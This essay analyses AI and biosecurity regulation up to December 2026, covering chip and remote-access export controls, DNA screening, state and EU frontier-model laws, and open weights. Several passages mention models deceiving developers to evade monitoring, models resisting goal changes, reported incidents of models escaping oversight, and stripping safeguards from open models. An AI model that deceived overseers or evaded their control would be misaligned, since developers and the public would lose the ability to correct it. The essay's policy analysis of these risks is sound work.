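According to the timeline in AFP's *AI and spies* (2026), the New York Times reported on 29 October that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newspaper wrote that American officials suspected a Chinese executive linked to Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of passing information to Beijing, and cited unnamed sources who suspected Megaspeed of steering Nvidia chips to China. The Chinese government called the spying claims baseless, and Megaspeed said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls. *AI and spies* also reports that Huang resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia had reinstated him by 23 November.

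Before Huang resigned, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer had demanded tighter limits on chip exports, according to *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026). Commerce announced the rule four days after the resignation. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, notes that Megaspeed was suspected of selling Chinese companies the kind of remote access that the rule restricts.

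Work on the rule probably began before the scandal. The rule is 132 pages long, which would be hard to write in 18 days, and Wiley Rein called it "long-awaited". According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act ten months earlier, on 12 January 2026. The bill would give Commerce clear authority over this kind of access.

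But an idea that had been around for years became a rule within weeks, even though identity checks had not become cheaper. In the same week that the House passed its bill, the administration relaxed chip controls when BIS (2026) moved some sales of chips such as the H200 to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. By November, appearing lenient had become much more politically damaging.

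The legal route also mattered, because an "interim final" rule takes effect before the public comments on it. In this case, comments are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson points out that this lets Commerce skip much of the normal process. It reduces W in the enactment condition, because companies lose the chance to delay the rule before it applies. The 2024 proposal lacked this protection from its opponents.

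Required checks on large purchases came after a scandal, so they aren't good evidence for the cost view. The alarm view explains the timing better, although it predicted an attack rather than a story about spies and smuggled chips.

### Synthetic DNA

DNA screening has been routine for longer than any other measure here. A company that makes DNA to order compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Large manufacturers formed a group to do this in 2009, and the group estimates that its members have about 80% of the world market. They have some reason to want the law to require screening, because competitors who skip it save money.

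Even so, the main Western governments have been slow to require it.

| Jurisdiction | Main step | Level for DNA makers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework told federally funded scientists to buy only from makers that screen | 0, since makers can decline to take part |
| European Union | The Commission proposed a binding duty in December 2025, as part of a Biotech Act | 0 until Parliament and the member states adopt it, then 2 |
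| United Kingdom | Guidance from October 2024 | 0, because the guidance is voluntary |

In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the American framework within 90 days, but they did not produce a new version by the deadline.

This counts against the cost view more than the cloud proposal does, because the measure is cheaper, more familiar and less controversial. Defenders of the cost view can question how much risk the measure removes. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. If screening is that easy to evade, its cost per unit of risk removed may be higher than it looks. But a legal standard could require better screening, and the suppliers' failure is a reason to adopt one.

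### Identity checks without a law

Some AI companies now check customers voluntarily. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name. That September, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, such as China.

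These checks suggest that a legal duty to verify customers would be affordable, at least for large developers. But a company chooses voluntary checks for its own purposes, such as stopping fraud or keeping competitors from copying its models, and they may not collect the information a regulator needs. Anthropic's checks, for example, didn't let it identify foreign nationals when the June 2026 export controls required that.

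### Is verification dearer than it looks?

Defenders of the cost view can reply that customer verification was not cheap. Reading an identity document takes minutes, but finding out who ultimately owns a company may mean searching corporate records in several countries, and a determined customer can hide behind a shell company. Wise expected the House bill to require records of individual transactions as well. The hosting industry complained of similar burdens under the 2024 proposal, which would have applied to small web hosts with many small foreign accounts. On this reading, lawmakers did not require verification because it was expensive, as the cost view predicts.

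This is a reasonable explanation for the general rule, but it works less well for large purchases. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, 760 chips cost about $1.7 million a month, so even a $4,500 bank-style review would add less than 0.3% to the first month's bill. A rule limited to customers of that size would have been cheap in 2024, but nobody adopted one. When the government acted, it chose a more demanding check than the one it had dropped, though for far fewer customers. The cost view helps explain the narrower scope, but not the timing or the choice of target.

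Low public concern may explain the delays better. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a screening rule removes 2 units of risk, costs 0.5 and meets opposition of 0.5. The right side of the enactment condition is then 0.25. If hardly anyone has heard of the problem and concern is 0.1, the left side is 0.2 and the rule fails. It passes once concern rises above 0.125. A cheap rule can therefore wait for years and then pass after a fairly small scandal, while an expensive one would need a much larger shock.

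Low cost would then help a rule pass but would not be enough to prompt one. DNA screening could still provide a better test than labels have, since no well-known attack has involved DNA ordered by post. If the EU adopts its binding screening duty before such an attack happens, the low cost of screening will explain the rule much better than alarm will.

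## Misaligned frontier models: was the costly risk neglected?

The cost prediction expects governments to do little about misaligned frontier models. At most they should make companies report on the problem (level 1).

By December 2026 three American states and the EU had passed laws on frontier models, and the American government had briefly forced two models off the market. These actions count against the prediction only if they address misalignment, and a rule on frontier models may only address people who use a model to hack or to build weapons. One test is whether the rule would still have a purpose if nobody ever tried to misuse a model.

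### What the three state laws require

California's law, SB 53, has been in effect since January 2026. New York's law and part of Illinois's take effect in January 2027. All three cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under SB 53, these large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to tell an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

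The law would still have a purpose if nobody misused AI models. The text of the law, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Developers' frameworks must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. If a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the deception can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

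It is harder to say how much the law requires. Publishing a framework is level 1. Developers must also comply with what they publish, which is closer to level 2, except that they choose the measures themselves. Suppose one company promises that outsiders will test every model for deception before release, and another says only that it will consider such tests. The law would require the first company to keep its promise but would require very little of the second. Either company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

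The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. In Illinois and New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.015% for one with $20 billion.

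Stricter versions failed in both California and New York. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down. He signed SB 53 a year later. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a bill with a level 3 rule that would have forbidden companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign only if the bill was amended, and by March 2026 the amendment had brought the law into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. This is some of the best evidence for the cost view, although California's governor gave a different reason for his veto, which was that SB 1047 singled out models by their size instead of by how people use them.

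Illinois's governor then signed a law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is the first to make large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Advocates had failed to get audits into the two earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in 2028.

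An audit of this kind is a named measure, so it is level 2, but it probably won't cost a developer much. If it took 24 months of staff time at $40,000 a month (both numbers are invented), it would cost $960,000, or about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. It is less clear how much the audit would help against misalignment. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditor checks whether the company did what its framework and the law require, so it could confirm that the company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the model has hidden aims.

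The California legislature acknowledged that it was asking little of the leading companies. It found that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. This is close to the distribution view's prediction of level 2 for measures that the leading developers already use. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, defends the approach on other grounds, calling mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

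The alarm view does less well here, because all three governors signed before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July. The break-in probably wouldn't have counted as a critical safety incident in California anyway, because a loss of control has to kill or injure someone to qualify, and the clause on deception excludes some tests.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act goes further, at least on paper. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must test such a model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The preamble mentions problems with control and alignment with human intent as well as deliberate misuse, so legislators were already considering misalignment in 2024.

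A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure.

1. For every such model, the developer considers four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The last means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
2. It tests for the abilities and tendencies that could lead to each one. For loss of control, these include deceiving people and resisting changes to the model's goals.
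3. It compares the results with criteria for acceptable risk that it wrote in advance.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model.

The code also calls for outside evaluators, except when a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find anyone qualified.

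Steps 3 and 4 are stricter than anything in the state laws, because a company that signs the code has promised not to release a model whose risk it finds unacceptable. Formally this is level 3, but the company writes its own criteria, so two companies could have equally deceptive models and only one would have to withhold its model. The AI Office can object to lax criteria, but it can't supply the missing test for hidden aims. Without that test, a developer may complete all five steps, find nothing and release a misaligned model. The code therefore seems to belong at level 2, close to 3.

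OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticized the rest, especially copyright. So at least for xAI, the safety duties were easier to accept than the other parts.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, 200 times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how it will treat a company with thin evidence about loss of control. METR's review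 of Anthropic's risk report suggests that even a fairly thorough company's evidence is thin.

### How Washington came to decide on releases

The federal government began to change its position on AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards, most noticeably among Trump administration officials. They had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws.

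This led to the executive order of 2 June, which asks developers for early access to their models. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then choose to ask whether an unreleased model fell within the scheme. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that the benchmark was the infrastructure a mandatory system would need. Just Security, a law and policy journal, expected the courts to quickly stop any attempt to require permits, because the order did not rely on a statute that allows them.

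On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department did something very similar by placing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both from all users until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous.

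The legal basis was also weak. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that a model's outputs don't exist until someone asks for them, and that the Commerce Department had said such potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had dropped.

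On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amounted to licensing, though none did alone, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning group and a frequent critic of Trump, but it says that people across the political spectrum have described the system this way.

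The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in early August and declined to publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many of the details were confidential. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. The framework is level 0 on paper but may be level 3 in practice.

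Very little of this seems to be about misalignment. The Brennan Center (2026) described the order as oversight of cybersecurity risks. The June controls followed a jailbreak, a way for people to misuse a model. As far as the public can tell, the government's benchmark measures a model's capabilities rather than its inclinations. A misaligned model could do more damage if it were good at hacking, so limits on the models best at hacking might reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment. But the June measures are mainly meant to prevent misuse.

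They are still hard to reconcile with the cost view. Withdrawing two leading products for 19 days is an expensive way to deal with a jailbreak, and the government did it with no vote and little warning. The enactment condition describes a legislature, where opponents can block a costly rule, but a president acting alone doesn't need to win a vote. The administration was also already fighting Anthropic in court over a Defense Department dispute, so it is hard to know how much of the motive was safety.

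### Auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX that set out four safety commitments without dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed dates with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
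|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a schedule for adding technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is complying |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). So the accord is level 0, though the companies will have auditors a year before the Illinois law requires them. Hiring an auditor is also about the cheapest measure a government could ask for if it doesn't specify what the auditor must examine.

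The accord might eventually cover misalignment. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the SI Force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, and that one of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to complete its work.

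Checking the companies' promises would take expertise that the government may not have. The Commerce Department's small AI testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that officials there have been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

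### Three bills in Congress

In September, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They cited that summer's incidents of models escaping human oversight, and complained that companies had not been fully open about loss of control in unreleased models. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three bills that respond to such demands. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the bills, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

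| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block a dangerous model | Government must approve an advanced model first | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Government can require them |
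| Level if enacted | 2, with power to impose 4 on a model | 3 | 3 |

The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet standards that the government sets.

The SAFE AI Act is also the proposal most clearly about misalignment. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, which matters because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release. The government could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

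Under the cost view, legislatures won't pass rules like the limits on growth, which reduce the risk by restricting the activity itself. If Congress passed those limits and the government used them, that prediction would be plainly wrong.

Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law (in September 2028 if it became law in March 2027), though the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. The delay may simply be the time needed to set up a regulator, unlike the deadlines in technology-forcing rules.

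None of the three is law, and bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc reported that the Senate's proposals that month, which included one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence (level 4), were not moving either.

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the think tank FAI. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and no Republican has formally joined it. The loss of Republican support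 may therefore have more to do with state powers than with the cost of safety.

Even a frontier safety bill can omit misalignment from its detailed provisions. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* examined the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' in one way, because it did not require anyone to be harmed. But it left out models deceiving their developers to evade controls, which SB 53 covers in the clause that deals most directly with misalignment.

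### Where each measure falls

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Level | Misalignment or misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 1, partly 2 | Both |
| New York's law | Starts January 2027 | 1, partly 2 | Both |
| Illinois's law | Starts January 2027, audits in 2028 | 1, then 2 | Both |
| EU duties on the most capable models | In force, enforceable since August | 2, close to 3 | Both |
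| June executive order | Voluntary, details secret | 0, perhaps 3 in practice | Misuse, mainly hacking |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Ended 1 July | 3 | Misuse and national security |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Ended in July | 0, perhaps 3 in practice | Probably misuse |
| SI Force accord | Voluntary | 0 | Unclear |
| Three federal bills | Not law | 0 | Both, most clearly in the SAFE AI Act |

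The last two columns show that the American government used its most forceful measures against misuse. The measures that definitely cover misalignment are gentler, and the strictest of them is European.

### Did the prediction fail?

One reading is that this risk was not neglected, since lawmakers wrote rules about it without waiting for a cheap remedy. In 2024 the EU told developers to assess and mitigate the risk of losing control of their models, although nobody had a mature way to do it, and it kept the duty in 2026 while delaying others. California included deception by a model in its definition of an incident. New York and Illinois followed despite federal pressure. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump had warned them not to.

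The June withdrawal was about misuse of a hosted model, and developers already have safeguards against that, even if one of Anthropic's had failed. It therefore doesn't belong on this list as a case of a government restricting a model before a mitigation existed. It shows that a government will impose a high cost on a frontier developer, but not that it will do so because of misalignment.

On the other reading, the prediction held in substance. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Almost all the binding duties are to report, to test, or to keep promises the company wrote itself. The rules cover all the largest developers but cost them very little to comply with, much as Europe's carbon price covers cement makers, who receive most of their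 permits free. California and New York each considered a stricter rule and ended up with a cheaper one.

If anything, the AI rules are more lenient than the comparison suggests. A cement maker can sell its spare permits, so it gains from each tonne it avoids emitting. A developer that halves the rate at which its models deceive people gains nothing comparable from SB 53. Liability of the kind in the SAFE AI Act would give developers a financial reason to reduce risk. If a model had a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, its developer's expected liability would be $2 million a year, and halving the chance would save $1 million of that.

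The right reading depends partly on the cut-off between levels 1 and 2. By the definition used so far, the EU regulates misalignment, Illinois will do so from 2028, California is borderline, and the federal government neglects it. So the prediction fails in Europe, holds federally and is close to failing in the states. It is more accurate about how strict the rules are. No government requires a developer to show that a model is free of hidden aims, or to reduce the risk by a stated amount. The EU comes closest, but it lets companies decide what level of risk is acceptable.

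The distribution view fits at least as well, because it is consistent with level 2 rules where the leading developers already comply, as they do with most of what the states and the EU require. On the alarm view, rules should come soon after a frightening incident. The three bills did follow the summer's incidents, but all the binding laws on misalignment came earlier.

A simpler explanation is Steinhardt's point that lawmakers can't limit something nobody can measure, however much they are willing to make companies pay. Lawmakers' response could distinguish this from the other explanations as tests for known misbehaviour, such as deception on a fixed set of questions, become standard. If they then set maximum rates of misbehaviour for frontier models, the lack of measurement had probably held them back. If they still only require companies to report their scores, the more likely reason would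 be the cost of meeting a limit or the companies' resistance to one.

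## Open weights: was misuse of downloadable models neglected?

Of the four test cases, open weights most resemble cement or farming in climate policy. Withholding the weights is the only sure protection against misuse, so the cost view predicted level 0 or 1. That prediction is right for most open models, but Europe and some American states put nearly the same duties on developers of the largest open models as on developers of closed ones.

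### What stops working after release

Most AI rules are written as if a company still controls its model. Anthropic could withdraw two models in June 2026 because its customers could use them but had no copies. A company that had published its weights could take down the files, but not the copies people had already saved. If the law required that company to keep a kill switch, the switch would not work on those copies either.

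Customer verification fails as well, because a download has no buyer to check. A government could instead check people who rent chips to run a model, but those people may not need many chips. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open models need specialised hardware and others run on a personal device. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the model, and renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $24 an hour. Eight chips is far below the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, which is about 760 such chips.

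Users can also remove a model's safeguards, which Simon Lermen and colleagues did to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. The developer may never hear about it, so requiring developers to report incidents achieves little.

Open weights also limit how long safeguards on closed models remain useful. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap persists, a hacking skill that is behind safeguards in a new closed model in January could be available in a downloadable model between May and August.

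### Europe's exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI systems unless they fall under its rules on high-risk uses, banned practices or transparency. It separately exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, neither of which has much to do with misuse.

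Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model counts as open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it and the developer doesn't charge for it. Meta's Llama licences don't qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

The exemption for general-purpose models ends where "systemic risk" begins, which the Act presumes at 10²⁵ training operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is

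operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, from the same year, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The presumption therefore doesn't cover every capable open model, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

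Above the threshold, the developer of an open-weight model must test it and reduce its risks, like any other developer. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold. According to the preamble, this notice is especially valuable for models that will be open-source, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The Act also lets the Commission ask a company to recall a model, but that is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

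People who remove a model's safeguards mostly escape the Act's duties for model developers. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on those duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

Enforcement also depends on what a company can know about its models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies run their most capable models themselves, so they can look up what happened. A company that only publishes weights would have much less to tell the Commission.

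### American law

In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised President Biden to monitor open weights rather than restrict them. The department assessed "marginal risk", the danger open weights add beyond that already posed by closed models or existing technology. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It suggested that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and restrict a class of models if it crossed them.

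Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most capable models but exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model. After dropping the rule, the Trump administration used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to encourage developers to publish open models.

A year later, the administration considered restrictions after all. In a highly critical article on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) describes talk of limiting open weights to fight Chinese AI. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign. Nvidia had a clear interest in opposing limits, since people who run their own models need chips. The support from OpenAI and Google is more surprising, because they sell closed models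 and the limits would restrict free competitors.

The state laws have no exemption for open weights. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts. A large developer that publishes a frontier model therefore has the same duties as one that hosts it. New York's amended law follows California's. But the threshold in both, 10²⁶ operations, is more than twice what was used to train Llama 3.1, and most of the duties don't apply to smaller companies. California also requires companies to protect unreleased weights from theft, but does not forbid publishing them.

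Federal bills have the same weakness after release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the bill would let the Commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model, or the model's deployment, on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could stop a company from publishing weights, but it could not affect copies already downloaded.

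The July bill, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have been stricter than the 2024 advice in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangerous information that is already public in similar form, but only if the public version comes "from a source other than a foundation model". So a company could not excuse its own model by pointing out that a rival's downloadable model gives the same help.

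### Would the SAFE AI Act end open releases?

The sponsors of the draft SAFE AI Act have not announced a ban on open weights. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not mention open weights. But a law can make publishing them impractical without forbidding it. Masnick raised this objection in July when Anthropic said it opposed a ban, replying that the company wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Someone could object to the SAFE AI Act on similar grounds.

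The Act's effect on open models depends largely on the safety standards, which the government would set later. If evaluators tested a model as its developer released it, an open model could pass as easily as a hosted one. If they first retrained it to remove its refusals, as an attacker would, a capable model might fail unless its developer had filtered the training data. Under that test, the Act could block open releases of frontier models until there are safeguards that survive retraining.

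Hashim and colleagues describe liability for models' unintended actions, which could have a similar effect. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each incident costs the developer $10 million. The developer of a hosted model fixes the fault after one incident and pays $10 million. If a developer instead gives away an open model, old copies stay in use and cause four more incidents a year for three years, so the developer pays $130 million in total.

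It is unclear whether developers would be liable for copies that strangers had altered. The liability rule may also not cover ordinary misuse, because a model that helps a criminal commit fraud is doing what its user intended. The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text in November, so they could settle both points.

Supporters of the Act can reply that it imposes no special requirements on open developers. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, said companies should show "they've done their homework before those systems go into wide use". A check before release is the only one that can work for open weights, which is an argument for applying it strictly. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, raises the same issue, except that the regulator would be making an almost irreversible decision each time it approved an open model.

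Any licensing scheme could also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. An American appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. People don't write or read weights the way they do code, but the precedent still gives lawmakers a reason to be careful.

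### Promotion in Washington, exemption in Beijing

Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in restricting them. In September 2026 it advanced a bill to encourage their adoption and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill had not passed, but it shows a gap in the five-step scale, which has no level for a government that promotes an activity instead of restricting it.

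On 16 October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access through an app, a website or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests that a Chinese company might need permission to publish a new model that uses restricted technology.

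The ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims, but the strictest provisions protect secrets. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, says the draft would prohibit exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), in Yicai Global, describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

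| Jurisdiction | Demands on most open models, as regards misuse | Demands on the largest open models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | None | Test, reduce risks and report | 0, then 2 or close to 3 |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | None | Publish a framework and follow it | 0, then 1 and partly 2 |
| United States, federal law | None | None in statute | 0 |
| China, October draft | None for technology already public | Perhaps a simplified licence for new releases | 0 now, perhaps 3 |

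### Why governments go easy on open weights

One explanation for this treatment, which follows from the cost view, is that no cheap mitigation exists. Another is that lawmakers value the benefits of openness, such as cheap tools for small companies and models that scientists can examine internally. A third is that restrictions would let foreign rivals dominate the field.

The dates suggest that rivalry with China was not the original reason for the open-source exemption. EU legislators agreed on it in December 2023, when the best-known open developers were Meta and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025. The Act's preamble justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth. Industrial interests also played a part, since the French government wanted to protect Mistral, but the feared rivals then were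 mostly American.

By 2026 the American debate was largely about China. Hedlin lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open models, and wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights and proposes a safe harbour that would protect American laboratories from some legal risks. Both favour encouraging American open models, and neither relies on the lack of a cheap mitigation to make the case.

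That lack can't be the whole explanation, because some partial measures are cheap and governments haven't specifically required them. Filtering the training data is one, at least for small models. A developer can also test what an attacker could make of a model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers retrained one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It was still less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already considered below its high-risk threshold. The EU's code of practice comes close to requiring such a test, since signatories should match a realistic attacker's effort when they evaluate a model. American law doesn't require it. But the test only measures the danger, so a defender of the cost view could say it isn't a mitigation.

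### The comparison with heavy industry

European governments use free permits partly to prevent carbon leakage, in which production moves abroad. If a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 100 tonnes but causes foreign factories to emit 30 tonnes more, it still reduces total emissions, but by 70 tonnes rather than 100.

Limits on open weights could do little to prevent misuse if only one country adopts them. An attacker needs only one good model, so the danger depends mostly on the most capable one available. If the best open models are Chinese, attackers could still download them after an American ban on publishing weights.

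The EU can also charge a levy on imported cement because it passes through customs, which a downloaded model file does not. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open models can work only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large hosting services are the obvious candidates, but someone who needs only eight chips can probably avoid controls on both.

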